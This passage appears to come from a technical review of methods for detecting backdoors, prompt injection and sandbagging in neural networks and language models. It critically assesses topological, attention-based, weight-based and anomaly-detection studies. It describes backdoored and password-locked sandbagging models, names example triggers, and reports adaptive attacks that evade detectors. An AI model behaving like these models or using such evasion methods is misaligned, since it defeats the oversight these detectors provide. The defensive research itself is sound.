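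All three pairwise correlations are zero, so the covariance matrix and its inverse are both diagonal. Co-activation graphs show no edges, and persistent homology, which starts from the same correlations, treats the features as three unrelated points. Only a count of triples reveals the dependence, because all three features would fire together on one input in eight if they were independent, and they never do. But 16,000 features form about 680 billion triples, over 5,000 times the number of pairs, so testing them all requires a correspondingly stricter correction for false alarms.

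Pairwise correlations are much less likely to miss this kind of dependence among sparse features. The covariance between A and C is P(A)(1 − P(A))(1 − 2P(B)), which is zero only if B fires exactly half the time. If A and B each fire on 1% of inputs, C fires on almost every input where either does, and its correlation with each is about 0.70. The problem therefore mainly affects raw neurons and the rare SAE features that are active on a large share of inputs.

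## Experiments comparing many clean and trojaned networks

In 2021 Zheng and colleagues used persistent homology to test whether backdoors change dependency structure in similar ways across networks. In their design, the researcher trains many networks of one kind, half of them with a backdoor, then measures each one's dependency structure and reduces it to a few numbers. The researcher then uses these numbers from labelled networks to train a classifier to distinguish clean networks from backdoored ones, and tests it on networks it has not seen.

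### Loops in trojaned image networks

Zheng and colleagues trained 140 copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Half the networks trained on ordinary digits, and the rest on a mixture that included digits with a trigger and a false label. Both groups classified ordinary digits about equally well. The researchers then ran images with and without the trigger through every network and measured the correlation between each pair of neurons' activations. They converted these correlations into distances and recorded which clusters and loops of neurons appeared and disappeared as they raised the distance threshold for connecting neurons.

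They found two differences, both significant at the 1% level. First, clusters merged at shorter distances in the trojaned networks. The researchers take this to mean that neurons there are more strongly correlated on average, which is a little broader than the result supports. In a network with 1,000 neurons, only 999 of the nearly 500,000 pairs merge two clusters, so the result shows that those pairs were more strongly correlated, but not whether the typical pair was.

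The other difference was that the longest-lived loop lasted longer in the trojaned networks. It often contained a strong correlation between a neuron in a shallow layer and one in a deep layer, which almost never happened in clean networks. Zheng and colleagues call this link a *short cut*. It is a correlation, so the two neurons need not have any direct connection. It makes a loop because neurons in neighbouring layers also correlate, forming a chain from shallow to deep, and the short cut joins the two ends of the chain. (In the invented four-feature example earlier, an extra link removed a loop because it cut across an existing ring.)

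The researchers also counted how many layers these links cross, using only images with the trigger. The 1,000 cluster-merging links with the longest distances crossed more layers on average in trojaned networks than in clean ones (p < 0.001). The longest link in each of the 500 most persistent loops also crossed more layers on average, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.017). Only about 10 of the 70 trojaned networks had short cuts that were clearly long, and the researchers did not explain what distinguished those networks from the rest.

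All of these measurements used images with the trigger, on which a working backdoor almost certainly makes some early and late neurons correlate. The result supports the proposed mechanism, but a defender doesn't have the trigger and so couldn't make these measurements.

The experiment also lacks a useful control, namely networks trained on marked digits with correct labels. The clean networks never saw the trigger in training, so they differ from the trojaned ones both in having no backdoor and in never having learned the pattern. Zheng and colleagues suggest that learning the trigger takes up spare capacity and makes more neurons active, so the control networks might show the same effect.

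*Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) uses a seemingly opposite pattern, treating a filter (a group of neurons that looks for one pattern across an image) as more suspicious if it correlates *weakly* with the rest of its layer on clean images. The two patterns are compatible because a backdoor can raise or lower correlations depending on the inputs. On clean images, a trigger detector correlates weakly with its neighbours, but when the trigger appears, it fires together with later neurons.

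### Detection from a few clean images

For a more realistic test, Zheng and colleagues gave the detector only a few clean images per network. They copied each image many times and set one random pixel, or a small patch, to a random value in each copy. Both differences between clean and trojaned networks remained significant in correlations measured on these altered images. They then described each network by 12 topological features, including the average merging distance and the longest loop lifetime, and trained a small neural network to classify it as clean or trojaned.

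They trained 500 networks for this test and trojaned half of them with a mark of the same shape in a random corner. They also used networks from the first round of TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme. Those networks classify artificial traffic signs, and their triggers are random polygons. The table gives AUROCs.

| Networks | Topological features | Summary of raw correlations | Best of three other detectors |
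|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, digits | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| ResNet18, digits | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| ResNet18, small photographs | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| DenseNet121, small photographs | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| ResNet50, TrojAI | 0.87 | not reported | 0.62 |
| DenseNet121, TrojAI | 0.69 | not reported | 0.63 |

The results in the first four rows come from small test sets. Each group had 120 or 140 networks, and the researchers held out a fifth of them (24 or 28) for testing, repeating the split five times. All the triggers in these rows had the same shape, so the classifier was never tested on an unfamiliar shape. It did worse on the TrojAI networks, which had more varied triggers, even when the architecture was the same (DenseNet121).

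Zheng and colleagues conclude from the middle column that inspecting the correlation matrix directly cannot reveal the short cut. The evidence for this is weak because their comparison classifier used only eight numbers computed from the matrix: its five largest singular values, which describe its strongest overall patterns, and its size after thresholding at three levels. None of these numbers shows which layers a correlation connects. Averaging the correlations between shallow and deep neurons would test for short cuts more directly, but the researchers didn't try it. They also didn't train a classifier on how active individual neurons are, so the results don't show that dependencies carry information that individual activity lacks.

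The other detectors may also have been stronger than the table suggests. *TEN-GUARD* (Hossain and Oates, 2024) tested two of them on TrojAI networks with the same two architectures. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that flips a network's predictions, scored between 0.72 and 0.74, whereas Zheng and colleagues had reported 0.56 and 0.42. Universal Litmus Patterns, which feeds optimised images to each network, scored between 0.78 and 0.82, compared with 0.62 and 0.63.

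Hossain and Oates's own method scored 0.87 to 0.89 on ResNet50 and 0.85 to 0.86 on DenseNet121. The method flags a network whose last-layer activations correlate significantly with those of a known backdoored network, so it measures similarity between models, not dependency between neurons. The two papers used different test splits, but the gap on DenseNet121 is large enough to doubt that the topological detector is better on that architecture.

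### Two theorems and their limits

Zheng and colleagues support their experiments with two theorems. The first concerns a single constructed example, in which the sign of an input's first coordinate determines its correct label and a trigger changes the second coordinate from negative to positive. Both the clean and the trojaned network have two hidden layers of four on-off neurons. The clean network uses only the first coordinate, so its neurons form two groups of identical neurons, with no loop.

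The trojaned network must reverse the label when the trigger is present, so its output is an exclusive or. Its first layer detects the sign of each coordinate, and each second-layer neuron fires on one of the four combinations of signs. If half the inputs have the trigger, each second-layer neuron has a correlation of about 0.58 with the two first-layer neurons that feed it. These links join all eight neurons in a loop, which appears at a distance of 0.42 and lasts until 1.33, a lifetime of 0.91.

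The theorem gives the distance between the two networks' lists of lifetimes as at least 0.9. Under the paper's own definition of that distance, it should be half the loop's lifetime, or about 0.46. The loop exists either way, but it isn't evidence that backdoors in general create loops:

- A clean network could have exactly the same hidden neurons and combine them differently at the output. Adding the two second-layer neurons that fire when the first coordinate is positive gives the correct label, trigger or no trigger. This clean network would have the same loop as the trojaned one.
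- The loop disappears if no input has the trigger. The neurons that detect the second coordinate's sign then never change, and those that still vary form the same two groups as in the clean network.

The second theorem concerns measurement error. Given enough inputs, the loop and cluster lifetimes that a researcher measures will be close to the true ones. For N networks with at most m neurons each, the required number of inputs per network is

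n ≥ 16R⁶ (log N + 2 log m + log(1/δ)) / (r⁴ε²)

where ε is the tolerated error, δ the accepted chance of exceeding it, R an upper limit on the product of any two neurons' activations, and r a lower limit on every neuron's average squared activation. With 140 networks, 1,496 neurons, a 5% chance of failure and an error of 0.1, the formula requires about 36,000 inputs, even in the best case of R = r = 1. If r falls to 0.1, the requirement grows by a factor of 10,000.

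This is a guarantee for the worst case, and far fewer inputs may be enough in practice. But it assumes the inputs are independent, and thousands of copies of a few images with one pixel changed are not. The theorem implies that sampling noise is unlikely to explain a difference measured with enough inputs, but it gives no reason to expect clean and trojaned networks to differ.

### Attention in trojaned BERT models

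Two members of the same team soon applied the population design to text. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained clean and trojaned versions of BERT, an early language model, to classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained 900 models on film reviews from IMDB and 475 on three other sets of reviews, and about half of the models were trojaned. The triggers were characters, words or short phrases.

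They studied attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token. These weights describe a relation between tokens within one input, not a dependency between features across many inputs. In some attention heads, most tokens give their largest weight to the same token, such as a strongly positive word or a full stop. When the trigger is present in a trojaned model, most tokens in many of these heads give their largest weight to the trigger instead, whatever the sentence is about. The table gives the percentage of IMDB models in which this happened in at least one head.

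| Where the head normally focuses | Trojaned models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Words with strong sentiment | 79% | 10% |
| Punctuation and special markers | 86% | 1% |
| Other tokens | 81% | 18% |

The switch accounts for part of the backdoor. When the researchers disabled every head that switched, accuracy on IMDB reviews with the trigger rose by about 31 percentage points. Since the trigger had worked on about 97% of these reviews, the model still got most of them wrong.

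Attention in the trojaned models looks normal on clean reviews, so a defender first has to find something close to the trigger. The detector of Lyu and colleagues inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into 80 clean reviews and keeps any word that flips the predicted sentiment in at least 90% of them. It also tries phrases made from the most promising words. If any word or phrase it keeps draws attention in the way described above, the detector classifies the model as trojaned.

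The method reached AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.97, but the test conditions favoured it. The researchers drew both the search list and the word triggers from neutral words in the same lexicon, so the search was likely to include the real trigger or part of it. A neutral word that reverses the model's classification of nearly every review is also suspicious even without examining attention.

Text may differ from images because randomly altered pixels can faintly resemble a trigger mark and partly activate its detector, while a randomly inserted word is usually nothing like the trigger word. If so, clean text with small random changes would be much less informative than Zheng and colleagues' altered images.

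*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes a later detector that uses a model's output scores instead of attention, because the scores look similar across language tasks. The detector still inserts a large set of candidate triggers.

### Replications and larger models

No one appears to have independently replicated the topological detector, though its code is public. In the TrojAI programme's final report of 2026, Reese and colleagues note that the detector's developers built and validated it on image classifiers, and suggest that it could work on other networks.

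*DeBUGCN* (Vartak, Hossain and Oates, 2025) also compares many clean and trojaned networks, but it turns each image network's weights into a graph and trains a second neural network to classify the graph as clean or trojaned. The graph's edges are the network's connections, which are the same for every input, so the graph contains no information about which neurons fire together.

Nobody seems to have tested the topological detector on a large language model either. The closest work is *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025), which applies persistent homology to six language models. According to *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* (2026), the 2025 study found that backdoor triggers and malicious instructions hidden in the input simplify the shape formed by a model's activations. The 2025 study compares inputs rather than clean and altered models, and examines whole activation vectors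 rather than correlations between neurons.

One obstacle is computation, because the loop calculation considers every set of three neurons. For 1,496 neurons there are about 557 million such sets, and the main computation took Zheng and colleagues an average of 28 seconds per network on a machine with 250 GB of memory. An SAE with 16,000 features has over 1,200 times as many sets of three. A defender would have to sample the features or ignore weak correlations, and a sample could easily leave out the few features that handle the trigger.

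### Learning from labelled examples

Obtaining enough labelled networks is a bigger obstacle. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers directly on networks' weights, which generally needed about 50 examples of each architecture. AuditBench averages only four model organisms per behaviour. Almost no one can train dozens of large language models from scratch just to build a detector.

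Training many networks for comparison takes less computation when each one is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a language model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They summarised each adapter's weights in 20 numbers, most of which measure how large the change is and how concentrated it is in a few directions. A classifier trained on these numbers correctly labelled all 100 new adapters for each model.

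This method uses weights and doesn't measure how features depend on each other. But the same adapters would suit a study that does, since they all modify the same original model and a single SAE could probably describe them all.

The new adapters had the same two triggers as the training examples, the string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", so the perfect score doesn't show that the classifier can detect backdoors with other triggers. A classifier trained this way may learn to recognise only one way of making a backdoor. Huster and colleagues tested for this problem, with mixed results. In one TrojAI round, where the test networks had different triggers and came from a different distribution, their classifier scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the best rival scored 0.93.

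Changing only the trigger lowered the classifier's score less in a smaller experiment with networks that recognise pictures of clothing. Huster and colleagues trained the classifier on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with another, and it scored between 0.83 and 1.00. They first sorted each network's weights by size. Without this step, the classifier scored between 0.45 and 0.63, because networks trained from different random starting points have their neurons in different orders. Topological features avoid this problem because they don't depend on the order of the neurons.

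Detection depends on how a backdoor was trained as well as on its trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) showed that a classifier trained on 100 example models can fail completely when an attacker trains the backdoor for longer and at a higher learning rate.

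## Experiments comparing triggered and normal inputs in one model

A defender who can't collect dozens of labelled networks can study the suspect model alone. They run trusted inputs through it and summarise its activations as a baseline for normal processing, then score each new input by how far its activations depart from that baseline. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but can't discover a backdoor this way until somebody uses the trigger.

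Researchers who test backdoor detectors know the trigger, so they can compare inputs with and without it. But the trigger also changes the text or image itself, so a detector can score well by flagging unusual inputs rather than detecting the concealed behaviour.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* means flagging inputs on which a model seems to reach its output by an unusual internal process. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), where ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. The example is a model that predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. The model may predict an image of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases,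 so only the model's internal reasons can distinguish them. The proposal is to find the normal reason for the prediction on trusted examples, where no tampering occurs, then check whether it still applies to each new input.

This requires a definition of a "reason". Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to base one on how mathematicians make educated guesses. The presumption is that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument to the contrary. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives examples from number theory, including a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem that Erdős and Ulam published in 1971, decades before anyone proved it.

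Under the presumption of independence, every dependency between a network's features needs an explanation. Suppose features A and B each fire on 10% of trusted inputs. If they were independent, they would fire together on 1%. If they actually fire together on 8%, the other 7 percentage points need an explanation, and inspecting the network might show that a third feature, C, switches both on. If A and B then fire together on a new input while C is off, the usual explanation fails, so the input is anomalous even though A and B often fire together.

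No existing detector works quite like this. Christiano and colleagues describe a simple but inadequate formal procedure for accepting sound uses of the presumption and rejecting spurious ones, and they leave open whether any procedure can do this. The detectors below instead flag statistically unusual activations, on the assumption that unusual reasons produce them. Even a perfect detector of unusual reasons would not settle how anomalies relate to bad behaviour, a problem Filan (2023) discusses in an interview with Mark Xu. A model may also process a strange but harmless request in an unusual way.

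### Beatrix and products of features

Beatrix uses products of features to detect backdoors in image classifiers. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, designed it for backdoors whose trigger changes from image to image. In the attack they studied most, a small network generates a separate pattern for each image. The pattern made for an image fooled the classifier at least 98.5% of the time on four datasets. With a pattern made for a different image, the classifier still gave the correct answer 81% to 96% of the time. A defender therefore can't find this backdoor by searching for one pattern that works on every image.

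Beatrix starts from the activations in one layer. The layer has n channels, and each channel has a value at each of m positions in the image. The *Gram matrix* multiplies two channels position by position and adds up the results:

G_ij = Σ_k v_ik × v_jk

where v_ik is the value of channel i at position k. Suppose a layer has two channels and three positions. On a clean image the channels are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), so their product is 0. On a triggered image they are (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), so it is 4. Each channel has the same average and the same peak on both images, and only the relation between them has changed.

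Ma and colleagues also compute higher orders of the matrix, which give more weight to strong activations:

G^p_ij = (Σ_k v_ik^p × v_jk^p)^(1/p)

If one pair of channels both equal 1 at four positions, and another pair both equal 2 at one position and 0 elsewhere, each pair has a first-order product of 4. At order 2, the results are 2 for the first pair and 4 for the second, so the second order separates a weak match spread over the image from a strong match in one place. The false-positive rate stopped improving beyond order 4, and the researchers used order 4 for their main comparisons.

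The defender next learns what is normal for each class, such as stop signs. They compute the matrices for about 30 clean images of the class, then record each entry's median across the images and its *median absolute deviation*, the median distance from that median. A few extreme images affect these numbers much less than they would affect an average and a standard deviation. The detector still worked when up to 5 of the 30 supposedly clean images carried triggers.

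To score a new image, Beatrix compares each entry with the normal range for the class that the model predicts. This range extends ten median absolute deviations on either side of the median. An entry outside the range adds its distance from the nearest limit, divided by that limit, while an entry inside adds nothing. For example, if the median is 5 and the median absolute deviation is 0.2, the range is 3 to 7, and a value of 10.5 adds (10.5 − 7)/7 = 0.5. The score is the average over all entries, and the defender sets the threshold using held-out clean images, for instance so that 95% of them pass.

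Beatrix can also assess whole classes. It collects inputs over time, splits each class into flagged and unflagged inputs, and tests whether the two groups could come from the same distribution. The table gives F1 scores on German traffic signs. F1 is 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision), where recall is the share of bad cases caught and precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

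| Detector | What it judges | Fixed trigger | Input-specific trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | Classes | 96.8% | 91.1% |
| SCAn | Classes | 96.2% | 36.9% |
| Activation Clustering | Classes | 92.5% | 11.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | Classes | 75.4% | 12.4% |
| MNTD | Whole models | 85.8% | 69.4% |
| Beatrix | Single images | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| SCAn | Single images | 91.4% | 75.3% |
| STRIP | Single images | 91.9% | 29.7% |

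Ma and colleagues summarise their result as 91.1% for Beatrix against 36.9% for the state of the art. The lower figure is for SCAn, the best established method for fixed triggers. The comparison with SCAn is fair, but another rival, MNTD, scored 69.4%. MNTD trains a classifier on thousands of example models and judges whole models, so its score isn't directly comparable. On single images, the gap between Beatrix and SCAn was wide on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs (97.2% against 33.0%), but much smaller on traffic signs.

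SCAn failed because it relies on clean and triggered images of a class having different average activations. It also assumes that both groups of activations are normally distributed with the same covariance. A fixed trigger shifts the average because every triggered image contains the same pattern. When each image has its own trigger, the two groups mix and their averages do little to distinguish them. The assumption of a normal distribution was also poor, since about 60% of features failed a normality test.

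The Gram matrix still contains information when the averages agree. If activations have mean μ and covariance S, the expected first-order matrix is

E[G] = μμᵀ + S

so two groups with the same μ can still differ in S, which is where dependency between features appears. The formula also shows that Beatrix doesn't measure dependency alone. If a single channel becomes stronger on triggered images, its products with all the other channels tend to grow as well. The high scores therefore don't reveal how much of the signal came from changed relations. A fairer test of dependency would rescale each channel to the same strength before multiplying.

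Half of the images in the single-image test had triggers, so precision was higher than it would be in use. The published scores imply that Beatrix flagged about 0.2% of clean traffic-sign images and 5% of clean CIFAR10 images. If one image in 1,000 had a trigger, Beatrix would raise about two false alarms for every correct one on traffic signs, and about 48 on CIFAR10.

The results were weaker outside images. On BERT models that classify comments as toxic or harmless, Beatrix caught 90% of triggers that replace letters with lookalikes and 75% of triggers that add a generated sentence, using a threshold that flags 5% of clean comments. Beatrix is also harder to apply to models that write text, because it compares each input with others of the same predicted class, and free-form answers have no such classes.

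Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about Beatrix and trains the model to give triggered images the same Gram matrices as clean ones. They point out that an attack strong enough to defeat the detector also damaged the model. Detection on CIFAR10 fell to 14% at a 1% false-positive rate, but accuracy on clean images fell to 70%. A milder version is more worrying because it reduced detection to 52% while clean accuracy stayed at 90% and the trigger still worked 95% of the time.

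### Quirky language models

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, applied mechanistic anomaly detection to language models. Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned *quirky* models, which make systematic errors when the name "Bob" is in the prompt. In these cases, the model always uses the same unreliable rule, which sometimes gives the right answer. When a prompt begins with "Alice", the model answers as accurately as it can, according to EleutherAI's *mad research update*. An anomaly detector distinguished the "Bob" prompts from the "Alice" prompts with an AUROC of 0.94.

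All the trusted prompts in that experiment contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing that Alice was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 that call for honest answers and 16 that call for the unreliable rule. They built their detectors from easy questions with four of the honest names, then tested them on hard questions with the other twelve honest names and twelve names that call for the unreliable rule. This made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

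Several of their detectors use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an activation vector x is from the trusted average μ while allowing for the trusted covariance matrix S:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance responds to broken dependencies between neurons as well as to unusual individual values. Suppose two neurons each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. An input on which both equal 1 has a squared distance of about 1.05. If one equals 1 and the other −1, the squared distance is 20, because the two neurons normally move together. Without the covariance, the squared distance would be 2 for both inputs.

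The *local outlier factor* compares how crowded the trusted examples are around an input with how crowded they are around its neighbours. Johnston and colleagues applied it to activations and to attributions, which are closer to the idea of an internal reason. To compute the attributions, they estimated how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if each attention head's output were replaced by an average or otherwise altered. A related detector used estimates of how much such changes would harm a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from the model's activations.

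The table shows average AUROCs for detectors that were given only trusted examples in advance. A dash means the study reports no average for that combination.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Effect on answer classifier, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
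| SAE features, Mahalanobis distance without covariance | – | 0.73 |
| Number of SAE features never active on trusted inputs | – | 0.74 |
| Classifier trained on misconceptions | 0.64 | – |
| Sensitivity to rephrasing | 0.51 | – |

The misconception classifier, modelled on the linear probes that Anthropic used to detect sleeper agents, was much less effective here. Detectors that also had a batch of unlabelled test examples did somewhat better. The best of them, which looks for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data, averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama.

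The SAE rows are the most relevant to whether dependencies between features matter for detection. One of these detectors ignores covariance and the other counts unfamiliar features, yet both did about as well as the full Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Across tasks and layers, the performance of the feature count and the full distance had a correlation of 0.99. Performance also depended closely on how far apart the average activations for honest and quirky prompts were. This suggests that the detectors mostly responded to shifts in individual features, but it isn't a clean test because the researchers did not score the same features both with and without covariance.

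The choice of task made more difference than the choice of detector, as the averages over all detectors show.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
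| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the failures have ordinary explanations. Llama never learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on hemispheres, sentence implication or science, so there was nothing to detect in those models. In the science data, over 99% of the easy answers were "true" and over 99% of the hard ones were "false", so even the honest test questions looked very different from the trusted ones. The failure on sentiment is real, because the models learned the quirk but the average detector did no better than guessing.

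Some of the successes are doubtful too. On modular addition, the detectors averaged 0.88 for a Mistral model that hardly changed its behaviour between the two groups of names. They also flagged quirky prompts about equally well when the honest answer and the unreliable rule's answer were the same. They may be detecting a different route to the same answer, as mechanistic anomaly detection should, or they may be detecting the names, which the model had seen throughout its fine-tuning.

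Attributions may carry some information that activations lack. Attribution-based and activation-based detectors agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.60), and attributions sometimes did modestly better than chance in layers where activations were useless. But a simple combination of the two detectors was no better than either alone.

### Attention heads that become alike

In the BERT models that Lyu and colleagues studied, tokens in many attention heads shifted their attention to the trigger. If many heads shift their attention to the same words, their attention patterns should become more similar. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, looked for this similarity in backdoored versions of Llama 2. For each head, they listed the attention weights from every generated token to every prompt token, then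 computed the cosine similarity between the lists for each pair of heads. A similarity of 1 means that two heads divide their attention in the same proportions.

They report that the 99th percentile of similarity across pairs rose from 0.91 on clean text to 0.99 on triggered text for a backdoor with a fixed trigger. It rose from 0.89 to 0.97 when the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, and from 0.93 to nearly 1 when the trigger had parts in different sections of the prompt. The sentence-structure result is useful because such a trigger has no single word for the heads to attend to.

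This measure relates parts of the model by comparing where two heads attend within one input, whereas co-activation is about whether they are active on the same inputs. The comparison also lacks a control with clean Llama 2 run on the triggered texts, so part of the rise could come from the unusual prompts or from the planted answers, which may be more uniform than ordinary ones.

Jin and colleagues used the similarity to repair models and don't report how often it detects individual inputs. They marked a head as suspicious if it closely resembled another head and strongly influenced the model's training error. They then trained the suspicious heads to imitate the average of the safe ones and fine-tuned the whole model on a few clean examples. On BERT sentiment models, this reduced the success of a fixed trigger from 99.7% to 11.2%. Fine-tuning alone reduced it to 53.4%, so the rest of the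 reduction came from changing the suspicious heads. Because they selected heads by both similarity and influence, the experiment doesn't show which of the two identified the right heads.

### The shape of a cloud of activations

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* applies persistent homology to whole activation vectors. Each point is one input's activations at its last token, whereas in Zheng and colleagues' work each point is a neuron. The clusters and loops therefore describe how the inputs are arranged, not which features depend on each other.

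The main experiment concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads for a user. It covers six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, none altered by the attacker. Each of the more than 62,000 examples combines a user's request with a retrieved document, and some documents contain a hidden second task. For each of five layers, the researchers drew 64 samples of 4,096 activations from clean inputs and 64 from poisoned ones. They described the clusters and loops in each sample with 41 numbers, discarded the numbers that largely repeated others, and trained a simple classifier on the rest. It classified every held-out sample correctly in all six models.

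The researchers call the difference between clean and poisoned samples *topological compression*. The name is a little misleading, because the poisoned activations are more spread out. They merge into clusters at longer distances and form fewer loops, which appear later and last longer. Clean samples had about 166 more loops on average than poisoned ones in the last layer of Mistral 7B, but only about four more in the first layer.

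The pattern has exceptions. In the last layer of the smallest model, Phi-3-mini, poisoned samples had more loops than clean ones, and in Llama 3 70B the direction of the difference varied from layer to layer. Part of the pattern could also come from a difference in scale alone. If poisoned activations had the same arrangement as clean ones but were 10% further apart, every cluster would merge later, and every loop would appear later and last longer. Only the number of loops would stay the same, so the loop count is the best evidence that the shape itself changes.

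### Locked and unlocked sandbagging models

The same study includes two password-locked models, made from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 wrote 3,347 questions resembling a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers trained the models on some of these questions and compared the locked state (no password) with the unlocked state on the rest, and the classifier again distinguished the two perfectly.

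If sandbagging compressed activations the way prompt injection does, the locked state would have fewer loops, and they would appear later. Every number in this table would then be positive.

| Layer | Llama: delay in loops when locked | Llama: loops lost when locked | Mistral: delay in loops when locked | Mistral: loops lost when locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.01 | 27 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 28 | 0.19 | 14 |
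| 16 | 0.05 | 135 | −0.04 | 11 |
| 24 | 0.12 | 62 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 28 | −14.65 | 9 |

Llama fits the pattern, but in Mistral the delay reverses from layer 16 onward. In the last layer, the reversal is about as large as the delay that prompt injection caused in the same model. The paper's conclusion that the signature is consistent across both kinds of attack is therefore too strong. With only two sandbagging models, which differ in their deeper layers, a defender would not know in advance whether to look for a delay or its reversal.

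### What the perfect accuracy means

The classifier judges groups of thousands of inputs, which is easier than judging single inputs. Suppose some measurement is a tenth of a standard deviation higher on triggered inputs. Classifying single inputs by that measurement would be right about 52% of the time. The average over 4,096 inputs differs by 6.4 standard errors, so classifying groups by their average would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The study found that samples of 100 were enough in later layers, but a defender would still need a batch of inputs that were either all triggered or all clean, and real attacks would be mixed in with ordinary traffic.

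The training and test groups also overlap. The 64 samples from each condition contain 262,144 activations in total, several times more than the whole dataset, so the same activations must appear in many samples. The paper does not explain how samples of 4,096 activations were drawn from the held-out part of 3,347 sandbagging questions.

Simple methods did almost as well on the harder task of classifying single activations. Linear discriminant analysis, which looks for one direction that separates two groups, was 99.5% accurate in the first layer of Mistral and 100% accurate in the other four. The researchers acknowledge this and value the topological method as a description of how the groups differ, but these results give no reason to prefer it to a linear method for detection.

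Above all, the texts differ, because a poisoned document contains an extra instruction and an unlocked prompt contains a password. Either addition could change the last token's activations whether or not the model misbehaved. In a separate analysis, the researchers sorted the injections by whether the model executed, refused or ignored them. In the middle layers, activations were more spread out for ignored injections than for clean prompts, much as they were for executed injections. Since a model that ignores an injection is behaving properly, at least part of the effect seems to come from the text.

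A sandbagging study needs a control for the effect of the password itself, such as an ordinary model given the same questions with and without it. Niyigaba and colleagues used a similar control when they measured how much rewording an honest prompt changed the links between attention heads.

The study also tested attacks that contestants had designed to evade other defenses. It found 4 loops in the attack activations and 12 in the clean ones. But the attack sample seems to have contained fewer points, since it produced 50 cluster lifetimes and the clean sample produced 64, and fewer points usually form fewer loops. The two groups also differed in style, because an AI model wrote the clean examples while the attacks came from the contest.

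### Neurons in neighbouring layers

A second analysis in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* comes closer to measuring dependency. For a single input, it plots each neuron position as a point whose coordinates are its values in two consecutive layers. Most points are close to the diagonal because each layer adds only a little to the running total it receives. Neurons whose values change a lot are further away, and the points around them can form loops. The researchers added up the lifetimes of all the loops for each input and compared the average totals for 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned inputs.

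In Mistral, clean inputs had the higher total in early layers, and poisoned inputs had the higher total from around layer 12. Llama 3 8B showed a similar crossover at about layer 15. In Phi-3-mini, clean inputs had the higher total in every layer.

The researchers then shuffled the neurons, pairing each value in one layer with the value of a random neuron in the next. In Mistral, the difference between clean and poisoned inputs disappeared. Shuffling doesn't change the values within each layer, so the difference must depend on how values are paired across layers. This is the study's best evidence that a relation between neurons changed, and not only their individual activity. The effect is local, since the real and shuffled results largely overlapped when the layers were ten apart.

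However, the method pairs each neuron position only with itself in another layer, so it cannot detect when two different features have started firing together. It may also be detecting only that a layer changes the running total more on poisoned inputs. That would scatter the points further from the diagonal, and the ordinary correlation between the two layers would show it without any analysis of loops. The researchers ran this analysis only on prompt injection, not on the sandbagging models, and they report averages instead of a detection rate for single inputs.

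### Where sandbagging sits in the activations

Tan and colleagues' causal study provides some evidence on whether sandbagging changes how a model's features depend on each other or only shifts their averages, although it did not measure dependency. They built 48 model organisms from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some were instructed to answer badly, some were password-locked, and some had learned through reinforcement learning to fail when the prompt announced an evaluation. The rest were password-locked and then retrained by circuit breaking.

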